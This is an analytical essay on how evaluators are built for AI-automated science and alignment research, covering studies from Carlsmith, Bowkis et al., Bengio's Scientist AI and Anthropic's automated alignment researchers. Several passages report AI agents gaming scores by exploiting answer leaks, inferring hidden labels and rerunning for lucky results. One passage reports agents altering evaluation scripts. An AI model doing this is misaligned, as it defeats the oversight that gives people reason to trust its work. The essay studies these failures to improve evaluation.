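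Machines have invented concepts on a small scale. Cao and Yang describe DreamCoder, a program-writing system that turns pieces of code recurring in its solutions into reusable functions, but people supplied its tasks and evaluator. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, could revise its own rules for deciding what was worth pursuing, but some of those rules earned high ratings by exploiting the rating system. Cao and Yang classify agentic systems such as The AI Scientist, Co-Scientist and autonomous laboratories as still dependent on outside standards, and they know of no system that clearly does without them.

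### Evaluating alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and parts of it are very hard to evaluate. In 2025, Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorted research into three kinds according to how people judge it:

- In "number go up" work, they look at a single measurement, such as a language model's error in predicting text.
- In "normal science", they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts and whether the mathematics is right.
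- In "conceptual research", neither experiments nor formal methods help much at the time, so they have to think about the work and argue.

Much alignment research is normal science. Researchers found, for example, that training a language model to write insecure code made it misbehave in other ways, and anyone with access to a model can repeat the experiment. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating this empirical work. Experiments on AI models run at computer speed, and researchers can examine a model's internal workings much more freely than a neuroscientist can examine a brain.

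Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual work, such as identifying new threats, developing overall safety strategies and clarifying what an agent is. People have a poor record of settling such questions, and in philosophy and politics they disagree for centuries. He adds that philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which answers are right, and that current AI systems already help him with conceptual questions.

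His conceptual category includes both questions that take too long to test and questions with no agreed standard for an answer. A prediction about the year 2050 has a true answer, but it arrives too late to be useful. Two philosophers may disagree about what would settle their dispute. In alignment, a test can also be too dangerous to run. Developers could learn whether a very capable system is safe by giving it real power and watching what it does, but a bad result might be irreversible.

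When the output is hard to judge, people can also examine the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still consider the authors' reputation and the peer review. Judging often requires evidence about both the output and the process. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect could hardly have invented it. The same alibi would prove little if the suspect were superintelligent. Similarly, a code reviewer may catch every honest mistake but miss a bug the programmer hid on purpose. For AI, evidence about the process includes how a system behaves across many situations and what researchers can learn about its internal reasoning and motives.

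A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual work too. The reader had found two very different figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating both experiments would have confirmed both figures. The reader's explanation was that the researchers behind the shorter figure had made a mistaken assumption and had actually measured how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between two cells. Somebody had to think of that explanation, because more measurements of the same kind would not have supplied it. If the reader is right, training on experimental results alone may not produce a good scientist even in biology.

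Carlsmith replied that his categories depend on how people can evaluate a piece of work, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. Likewise, once someone suggests that the two experiments measured different things, biologists can check. He also expects companies that want to automate biology to work hard on this kind of thinking, which would benefit alignment research.

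The reply answers the objection for proposed ideas, but it is weaker against the reader's follow-up about missing ideas. A scientist can usually confirm a gap that an AI reviewer points out in a paper, but can't confirm that nothing is missing when the reviewer finds no gaps. The A-Lab's X-ray software had this weakness because it never checked whether a known disordered compound would fit the measurements equally well.

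### Fuzzy tasks and shared errors

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents do most of the research on whether their successor is safe. They argue that even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work, the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

The argument depends on *fuzzy tasks*, which lack clear criteria for success. Some are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a system's behaviour in the world, and combining many pieces of evidence into one estimate of risk.

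Training on human approval makes errors harder to find in these tasks, because it removes the kinds of mistakes that reviewers reliably notice and leaves the kinds they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under examination that it is being tested. Agents also produce research faster than people can read it, and later work may use arguments that no human can follow.

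The errors may also be correlated, since copies of one model share the same training and human reviewers share biases. To see how much this matters, suppose ten papers each test whether a new model is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. A safe model passes each test 90% of the time and a scheming model 30% of the time. If the model was equally likely to be safe or scheming before the tests, and the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 1 in 59,000.

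Now suppose all ten tests rest on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming model passes as often as a safe one. After ten passes, the probability of scheming is about 1 in 21. A hundred more papers that rely on the assumption would hardly change that figure, even if each were free of mistakes within its stated assumptions.

Science usually recovers from shared errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and then relativity led the field to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a shared error, because developers could deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

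They don't measure how often errors go undetected, so their argument shows that a danger exists but not how large it is. They propose ways to measure it. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Researchers could also use tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, and test whether a method of supervision brings the non-experts' verdicts closer to the experts'. To reduce the problem of correlated evidence, an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies and be scored on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies alone.

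### Carrying skill over from checkable tasks

The simplest hope is that training a model on mathematics and programming will also improve its work on tasks that nobody can check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a mild version of this. They trained copies of a small language model (four billion parameters) on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies practised mathematics problems and earned a reward when a program confirmed the final answer. Others practised open-ended conversation, and a reward model scored their replies. They then tested every copy on both kinds of task. The conversation score is how often another language model chose the copy's replies over a fixed opponent's.

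| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on checked mathematics produced 45% of the gain that conversation training achieved on AlpacaEval, and 71% on Arena-Hard. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, did not close the gap, scoring 30.3% and 65.0%. Skill also carried over from conversation to mathematics, where the conversation-trained model did almost as well as the mathematics-trained one even though its training used no answer key. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning.

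Conversation is an easy case, because people can usually tell whether a reply is helpful. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can also judge writing well enough to train models on it directly. A model that writes well therefore need not have learned to do so from mathematics, so its writing doesn't prove that skill spreads from checkable tasks, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

Choosing what to research is closer to the hard case. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested eight language models on this choice. Each model saw the goals and results of recent machine learning papers. For each paper, it had to choose between a next step that its authors had recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. The researchers asked every question twice, swapping the order of the options, and marked a model correct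 only if it chose the recommended step both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and the models scored between 45.0% and 67.5%.

In a small pilot, people chose the authors' option 61.1% of the time, but they saw each pair only once, so random guessing would have scored 50%. The authors' choice is also a doubtful standard, because a rule that always picked the option worded more like the paper would have scored 80%, more than any of the models, without any judgement about research. Trehan and Chopra therefore treat agreement as a description of the models' preferences and don't count disagreement as a mistake.

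*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with what researchers went on to publish. The agents reached about 26% of the human level at matching the literature that the new papers cited, and 18% at matching the papers' ideas. They often took up the same problems as the researchers but seldom proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to the ones that no human paper shared, which suggests that most of these were weak ideas rather than good ones that researchers had missed.

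Models seem to improve steadily when someone else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models fixed AI research problems and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The models' final scores relative to a human expert doubled every 14.6 months between 2023 and 2026. The benchmark can measure this improvement because each of its eight tasks has a score. The three studies fit the view that models choose experiments better than they choose problems, but the studies use different models and standards, and none isolates the effect of training on checkable tasks.

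Other experiments show how transfer can fail. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to get truthful answers on a hard task without using any correct answers to it. One method trained a simple classifier to detect truth from a language model's internal activity on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to solutions of word problems. Such methods had performed well on standard datasets. The researchers made the datasets more realistic, for example by adding a character who agreed with one of the solutions, whether or not it was right. No method was reliable under all their conditions, and combining methods helped only partly. They used models from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

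Replacing the answer key with rewards based on the model's own outputs also works badly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares rewards based on a model's confidence with rewards based on the majority vote among its answers. Under long training, only models already specialised in mathematics improved, and only with majority voting. The others raised their reward without getting better at the task.

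A more basic problem is that nobody can measure transfer to a task they can't evaluate. Carlsmith suggests studying transfer where it can be measured. Researchers can train a model on the easiest physics problems, test it on somewhat harder ones, and use the pattern to predict its performance on problems too hard for them to grade. This is reasonable if difficulty increases gradually, but less convincing when the model goes from solving physics problems to judging a new concept, which differs in kind as well as in difficulty.

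### Supervising the steps

People may be able to judge the steps of a piece of work even if they can't judge its conclusion. OSVerify judged proofs by their steps and caught more invalid ones than voting on whole proofs did. But proofs are especially suited to this, because a valid proof consists entirely of valid steps. An experimental study can have no wrong steps and still fail to support its conclusion if the researchers measured the wrong thing.

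Bowkis and colleagues identify two further obstacles. The first is that some of the steps will be fuzzy, such as deciding how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a much larger one. Splitting the work still helps if each of these judgements is easier than the original one, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. The second is that someone has to combine the judgements. Existing methods are mostly designed on the assumption that this is straightforward, as it is in a logical argument. But as the ten safety tests show, correlated evidence can mislead a person who has assessed every item correctly.

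AI systems can help the supervisors by dividing up the work, criticising it or debating one another. Carlsmith doubts that this help can make up for every lack of knowledge. He thinks a large team of ordinary online workers would struggle to assess a new result in string theory, however finely the task was divided. He is more hopeful about research at the level of the best human experts, because the gap in the supervisors' knowledge would be much smaller.

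Written criticism also gives a model more information than a single score. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a method for fuzzy tasks where experts have time to read only a few answers. A reward model trained on the experts' comments supervises the main model until the reward model's scores start to diverge from the experts' opinions. Training then stops, the experts comment on new answers, and the reward model learns from those comments. Reward models that learned only from the experts' numerical scores were much less robust. Because the experts judged finished answers, the result doesn't show that supervising steps works, but it does suggest that experts' reasons are worth collecting along with their verdicts.

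For conceptual research, Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. both propose experiments but report no results. Carlsmith suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, finding people who can't spot them, and testing whether those people can spot them with AI help. This would test whether supervisors can find mistakes that an expert knew how to insert, but not whether they can find mistakes that no expert has recognised.

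### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio proposes a Scientist AI that would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would not be trained on human approval. LawZero, the nonprofit he leads, published a formal safety case for it in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a non-agentic predictor that learns from a fixed collection of records. Every record must be one of two kinds. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that someone said something, with the source and the date.

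The distinction matters because most text consists of claims that may be false. Suppose the predictor gives a drug a 10% chance of working, and a company then announces that it works. If the company would make that announcement 90% of the time for a drug that works and 30% of the time for one that doesn't, the probability should rise to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = 25\%.$$

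A model that only imitated the company's text would learn to repeat the announcement, whereas the predictor has to account for why the company made it. One possible reason is that the drug works.

In principle, the records and a broad set of starting assumptions determine the right probability for every statement. Training moves the predictor's estimates towards those probabilities. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for the records, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this as central to the safety case, because training that never rewards influencing people gives a system no reason to learn manipulation.

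The predictor's evaluator is therefore a fixed database, as AlphaFold's was, plus a penalty for inconsistent probabilities. This is a strong check for measurements and proofs. For a claim that nobody has verified, training can check only whether the claim helps explain the records and fits the other estimates. Bengio and colleagues assume that training will favor good factual explanations, and that what the predictor learns from verified facts will extend to subjects with few of them. They say both assumptions still need testing. The proposal thus relies on the same kind of transfer as the hope that skill in mathematics will spread to other work.

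It also isn't clear how the predictor would deal with unsettled standards. It can estimate whether a statement is true, but "this concept is worth keeping" may not have a definite truth value. It could instead estimate whether a hundred papers will use the concept by 2040, but that would bring back the problems of using citations as a proxy. Cao and Yang object more generally that this kind of inference usually chooses among hypotheses in a language people have already fixed. Bengio and colleagues allow hypotheses of any length in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code, so a new concept can enter as a definition. That largely answers the objection in principle, but in practice the Explainer would still have to find the right definition among an enormous number of useless ones.

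The safety case concerns a different question, whether training might accidentally produce a predictor that causes serious harm. Its main theorem has the form

$$\text{probability of a dangerous predictor} \le C \times R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. $C$ limits the factor by which training can increase that share. For illustration, if $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm would require many coordinated false reassurances, and that $C$ is small because training never rewards the harm or anything that leads to it.

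The theorem doesn't establish that either quantity is small in a real system, so most of the disagreement is about those two arguments. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of work by Bengio and others on limiting harm, asks whether developers can enforce the conditions of such a guarantee without assuming the safety they wanted to prove. The July paper acknowledges several gaps. It gives requirements for sorting text into facts and claims but no finished method, and it doesn't fully rule out that a predictor might have beliefs it can't express in words. It also measures danger using the available data, so an honest predictor could miss a hazard that the data don't show.

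*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short in theory and practice, and that if it succeeded it would lead to the same alignment failures as agentic AI. Other critics expect that a system that only answers questions would lose out to systems that act. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that developers could turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which actions would probably achieve a goal safely. He believes similar guarantees would apply, but the July safety case doesn't cover such agents. Cost is another obstacle, because LawZero had raised about $35 million and training a system to compete with the leading models would take billions.

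A predictor trained on fixed records also can't make the measurements it lacks. It could estimate that a drug has a 25% chance of working and identify the experiment that would best settle the question, but someone would still have to run it. LawZero's design leaves such actions to separate code that people can inspect, and the predictor would block any action it judged too risky.

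## Who builds the evaluator, and whether that work needs an agent

Running experiments is only one part of building an evaluator. Somebody also has to choose what to measure, close the loopholes that a search finds, and notice when a good score no longer means a good answer. In the best-known cases, people did all of this work:

| Task | AlphaFold | AlphaEvolve | GNoME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure | Biologists and Google DeepMind: how far atoms lie from their measured positions | Users: a scoring function for each problem | Materials scientists: energy above the hull |
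| Obtaining the data or instrument | Laboratories: about 170,000 structures, perhaps $15 billion to recreate | Users: a program and some computers | Physicists and chemists: decades of work on DFT and ten years on the Materials Project |
| Closing loopholes | CASP's organisers: blind tests | Mathematicians: exact numbers and interval arithmetic | Mostly left open |
| Noticing that score and aim differ | Biologists: failures on ligands and moving proteins | Mathematicians: polygons that looked wrong | Outside chemists, after publication |

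The work needed to build an evaluator varied widely. A programmer could write the check for a cap set in an hour, but only because mathematicians had already defined cap sets exactly. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) cites AlphaEvolve's need for a metric defined in advance by a human expert as a reason not to build on it. Even extensive work on an evaluator doesn't guarantee a good choice of measure. GNoME's energy calculations, for example, drew on decades of research but left out disorder.

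### Research questions that people had already turned into scores

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) automates the search for better programs once people have chosen the measure. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on "scorable tasks", in which a program's output receives a numerical grade. A user supplies a description of the problem, the metric and the data. A language model writes a program, ERA runs and scores it, and the model then rewrites one of the programs tried so far. ERA favours high-scoring programs but sometimes returns to one it has rarely developed, so it can back out of a dead end.

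Measurements of gene activity in single cells differ between laboratories for technical reasons, and one of ERA's tasks was to write software that removes those differences but keeps the biological ones. An evaluator that scored only the removal would give a perfect score to a program that made all cells look identical. The public benchmark that ERA used therefore combines 13 metrics, some for removing technical differences and some for preserving biological ones. Other researchers had worked out that balance before ERA started. ERA then produced 40 methods that beat every published method on the benchmark's leaderboard. It had optimised them on a separate dataset, which makes it less likely that they merely fit the benchmark.

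For COVID-19 hospital admissions, ERA used the score that American forecasting teams already used to compare their forecasts. Its average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the official combined forecast. But ERA made its forecasts after the season had ended, while the official teams forecast live. Fourteen of ERA's other strategies also beat the official forecast, in a comparison that covered only three weekly rounds.

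Aygün and colleagues separate this kind of work from "genuine scientific discovery", which they say requires reasoning about theories and causes. They mostly tested ERA on predictive software because a machine can score it rigorously. ERA's results are therefore strong evidence about searching once a good measure exists, but they provide hardly any evidence about how to find that measure.

### Systems that revise their own objectives

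A fixed score usually leaves something out, and chemists often discover what by looking at the top-scoring candidates. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system that automates this step. An inner loop searches for high-scoring candidates. An outer loop of language-model agents examines the results, proposes new objectives, writes programs to score candidates against them and restarts the search. Scientists can join in the analysis and the planning, comment only on the analysis, or leave both to the agents.

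In one test, the researchers gave SAGA three starting aims for designing antibiotics against *E. coli*: kill the bacteria, spare human cells and differ from known drugs. A search using only these aims favoured molecules that would make poor drugs. Without human help, SAGA found that predicted antibacterial activity tended to rise as drug-likeness fell, and that many top-scoring molecules contained chemical groups the body breaks down quickly. It added a score for each problem, and later candidates improved on both.

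The team then made the 28 best molecules. Four of them stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth when combined with a compound that weakens the bacteria's outer membrane, and one of the four did little harm to human cells at its effective dose. The laboratory tests covered only SAGA's molecules, so they don't show how much the added objectives helped. Drug-likeness and stability in the body are standard concerns in medicinal chemistry, so SAGA was identifying which familiar requirements were missing. That is useful, but easier than recognising a problem that no chemist has described.

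Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, call writing and improving scores "objective engineering". They made it part of a search for faster programs to solve 3-SAT, a puzzle with many true-or-false variables and rules such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". A solver has to find values that satisfy every rule. They used *planted* puzzles, each built around a hidden solution, so at least one solution was certain to exist.

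Checking a solution to such a puzzle is trivial, but judging a solver is harder. One that is fast with 100 variables may be hopeless with 2,000, and testing every design on the largest puzzles would cost too much. The search therefore needs a proxy that predicts performance on large puzzles from cheaper tests. Language models wrote 42 such proxies and 414 solver designs, and the system combined the proxies as follows:

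1. Each proxy ranks all the designs.
2. A program calculates how well each pair of rankings agrees, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).
3. A proxy gets more weight if it agrees with the others and if it is recent.
4. The weighted average of a design's ranks determines its place in the final ranking.

If $\tilde\tau_i$ is the median agreement of proxy $i$ with the others, and $a_i$ is the number of rounds between its creation and that of the newest proxy, its weight is proportional to

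$$\max(\tilde\tau_i,\,0)\times 0.9^{\,a_i}.$$

Suppose three of four equally old proxies rank the designs identically and the fourth reverses the order. Each of the three has a median agreement of 1, so they share all the weight. The fourth has a median of −1 and gets none. That is right if the fourth proxy is faulty, but if the other three share a mistake, the method discards the only good measure. Zhang and colleagues recognise this danger and have another language model review the weights, but all their agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.2, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

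On new puzzles with 2,560 variables, the leading solver needed a median of about 655,000 steps. A tuned version of the original solver had solved fewer than half of the puzzles after 25 million steps, so its median was more than 38 times as high.

A comparison with fixed scores casts doubt on whether the evolving objectives were responsible for the good results. Zhang and colleagues ran the same search twice with a single proxy written by an expert. One run stalled at puzzles with 640 variables. The other produced an even better solver, which needed 68,000 steps at 1,810 variables, compared with 125,000 for the best solver from the combined proxies. The runs are too few, and their outcomes too different, to establish which approach is better on average.

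The expert's proxy had a loophole. It ranked one solver second out of hundreds because the solver's results on small puzzles fitted a favourable curve, although the solver had never been tested on more than 320 variables. The combined ranking put that solver 172nd. Zhang and colleagues still had to choose by hand how to compare the runs, and they used the largest puzzle size at which a solver succeeded more than half the time. They observe that a score for judging scores "simply pushes the same specification and gaming problem up one level".

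### Tests and training environments written by models

AI developers need a huge number of evaluators, because each programming task used to train a coding agent requires its own test. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that built 807,693 such tasks from changes that programmers had published on GitHub. For each change, the agent installs the software and writes a test that must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. If the test doesn't do both, the agent revises it. On a sample of changes, these revisions raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

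Some tests met this condition by searching the code for the text of the repair instead of running the software, so the researchers added a model that rejects such tests. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that simple checks can similarly approve a setup that never ran the intended tests. The method is still spreading, and *GLM-5* (2026) describes another automated pipeline that built over 10,000 coding tasks in nine programming languages.

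The agent in *SWE-Universe* started from bugs that people had already found, fixed and written tests for. The fixed code gave it a known right answer. Even with this help, some of the finished tests don't match the task's description, and a model that judges the quality of the tasks agrees with human labels only 79% of the time.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models less help. It asked 19 models to write checking programs for 222 tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request or repairing software, using only the information available to someone doing the task. It tested the programs on 4,993 hidden answers. Programs by the best model, GPT-6 Astra, accepted on average 67.4% of valid answers and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. At those rates, if one candidate in 100 were valid, only about 11% of the accepted answers would be valid.

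The rejection rate also makes the models look better than they are, because a program that rejects everything will be right about every invalid answer. About a third of the programs in a separate set by GPT-6 Astra rejected everything. One, for a credit-card task, rejected all nine valid answers because they used a harmless look-up that the model had left off the program's list of permitted operations. The model's tests could not have revealed the omission, because its own trial answer hadn't used the look-up. Yin and colleagues repeatedly found that the models tested their programs on answers that shared the programs' mistaken assumptions.

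A program that rejects everything is easy to catch, because anyone with one valid answer can test it. Evaluators built by people also had serious faults. Yin and colleagues took 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and had to discard 45 because of confirmed defects. In 35 of the 45, the benchmark's software counted skipped tests as passed.

Feedback can improve an evaluator. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) gives a model a small checking program, along with examples of answers the program wrongly passed or rejected, and asks for better versions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to scientific benchmarks in *AutoSciBench*. One agent writes a question with its data and answer, and other agents try to solve it. If they find a shortcut, such as reading the answer off a single tool's output, the first agent redesigns the question. In computational biology, AI agents' average accuracy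 was 22.4 percentage points lower on the resulting questions than on a human-written benchmark, and in materials science it was 25.5 points lower. The resulting questions also received higher average quality ratings. People had set the aim of writing difficult questions with definite answers, and the agents pursued it by closing loopholes they had seen other agents use.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

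In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on a problem in alignment, that of training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This problem stands in for the difficulty people may have in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main experiment, a small language model judged which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and a larger model learned from these imperfect labels.

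The score was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy on test questions, and the ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

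In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed ideas, wrote and ran the code, posted their findings on a shared forum and submitted predictions to a server that returned the PGR.

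People gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made less progress. More detailed instructions made the results worse. In preliminary trials, agents required to follow a fixed sequence of steps went straight from a plan to full training, whereas agents without one first ran small experiments to test whether an idea had promise. The freedom to plan was therefore useful even though people had already built the evaluator.

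The best method carried over to mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, and partly to programming, with 0.47, about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made programming results worse. The researchers also used Anthropic's production training system to try a method on Claude Sonnet 4. That method had earlier scored 0.78, but here it gained half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect it didn't work because they drew out the large model's own judgements too crudely. One trial of one method doesn't rule out better results later, but the 0.97 comes from two small models and a particular dataset, and success with production models remains to be shown.

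The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the answers. Others ignored the weak teacher and worked out the answers directly, used the returned scores to infer hidden labels, or repeated the training until a lucky run scored well. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers detected and disqualified the entries Anthropic describes. The company concludes that such work needs tamper-proof evaluations and human inspection of results and methods.

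People did most of the work on the evaluator. They chose the PGR as the metric and picked this problem because, unusually for alignment research, it has a single objective measure of success. They built the datasets, removed patterns that might reveal the answers, and decided which high scores didn't count. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to "designing evals".

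*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, extended the approach to ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and following harmful requests. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure, devising training methods and scoring them on three to five public benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The evaluator combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one share is zero. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and the researchers kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents.

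The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting flawed goals). On all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. The gains didn't carry over in this way when the agents optimised a single benchmark, so using several varied measures mattered. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best idea from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods per failure and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly for repeating runs in the hope of a luckier score.

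The winning methods made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The methods still passed the evaluator's check on general abilities because its samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues found the decline by examining the separate results, and they say the check rules out a collapse in abilities but does not prove that they were unchanged.

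In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released model. This is more encouraging than the April trial on a production model. But the agent had optimised against the same automated audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures.

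People again selected the failures and the benchmarks, and inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers by hand before accepting each benchmark. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods, and people refine those methods. The agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark.

### Whether the work needs an agent

The claim that building an evaluator is agentic work conflates the abilities to act in the world, choose goals, and revise a measure in response to feedback. Whether the work needs an agent depends on which ability is meant.

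The need for experiments doesn't show that an AI system must be an agent. Measuring a protein or testing an antibiotic requires action in the world, but laboratory staff or robots following fixed instructions can take that action while the AI system only analyses the results. Mathematics and programming require very little such action.

Choosing ends means deciding, for example, that an antibiotic should spare human cells. People set the overall goal in all the systems above, including SAGA, which added only intermediate objectives. People can keep doing this, so a machine could help build evaluators without choosing any ends. These systems provide no evidence about how well a machine would choose ends.

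The need to revise evaluators is the best argument for agency. A flaw in the score can't be detected from the score alone, because the flawed candidate scores very well. Somebody has to keep the aim in mind, check whether high-scoring candidates meet it, and change the evaluator when they don't. Nobody can finish this work in advance, as the unexpected tricks of Anthropic's agents showed. Observing, comparing and correcting in order to reach a goal is very close to what "agentic" means here.

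The simplest objection to using an agent is that a model can write an evaluator in one pass and people can check it. That would work for the cap set problem, where the program is short and the definition is exact. *VerifierBench* does not test this arrangement, because nobody reviewed the programs before scoring. But its models wrote many faulty programs even though they could test and revise their drafts, so people would have had a lot to correct.

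A better objection is that revision doesn't need an agent either. In *AutoPyVerifier*, a fixed procedure collects the errors and a model suggests corrections. The aim is given as a task description and labelled examples, and the model only has to turn one text into another. Zhang and colleagues likewise fixed the roles of their models and the order of the steps. A system can therefore compare a score with a separately stated aim without choosing its own course of action.

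This objection is convincing when people can describe the aim or label examples of it, but less convincing when nobody thought to look for the discrepancy. The chemists who criticised GNoME and the A-Lab had to decide which older compounds to compare with the new ones, and a fixed loop makes only the comparisons its designers included. But disorder is covered in chemistry textbooks, so a language model asked only "Why might this prediction be wrong?" about each crystal could well have mentioned it.

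In practice, agents have advantages. The agent in *SWE-Universe* had to install unfamiliar software and find out why it failed, a task that would be hard to write down as a fixed procedure. But letting agents work on their own evaluator is risky. In early trials with fewer restrictions, Zhang and colleagues saw agents alter the evaluation scripts and drift from the original goal.

The evidence supports the weaker reading of the argument's third step, that people acting as agents built the evaluators and that AI agents can now do some of this work. It doesn't establish the stronger reading, that only an agent could do it. The case for the stronger reading is strongest for discrepancies that nobody has described, but even AI agents have had little success with those so far.

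### Who evaluates the evaluator

If a model writes an evaluator, somebody has to check it, and the check may need checking too. Adding more models does little to end this regress. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable evaluators, reports that nine leading models acting as judges are worth only about two independent votes because they make similar mistakes. In the earlier formula for panels of judges, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

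Testing an evaluator on known cases also has limits. If its false-positive rate is $f$, the chance that it correctly rejects all $n$ independent bad candidates is $(1-f)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/f$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, people must test it on about 300 bad candidates and see no false positives. Showing that the rate is below one in a million, as a search for very rare discoveries would require, takes about three million. Even that wouldn't be enough if the search later produced candidates unlike those in the sample.

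The regress of checking evaluators ends when people reach something they can trust for other reasons. For a formal proof, this is a small set of logical rules and a statement short enough to read. People can check a weather forecast against the weather ten days later, and the coding tasks built from GitHub against a repair that programmers had already made. Yin and colleagues checked the models' programs against hidden answers, and checked the labels on those answers against the benchmarks' own software. Where the two disagreed, they went back to the task's written requirements.

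Each of these checks is slower than the evaluator it supports, but people need it far less often. A scoring program may run a million times, but mathematicians only have to read it once, and again whenever a result looks suspicious. This fails for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because the last check is then no better than the ones before it.

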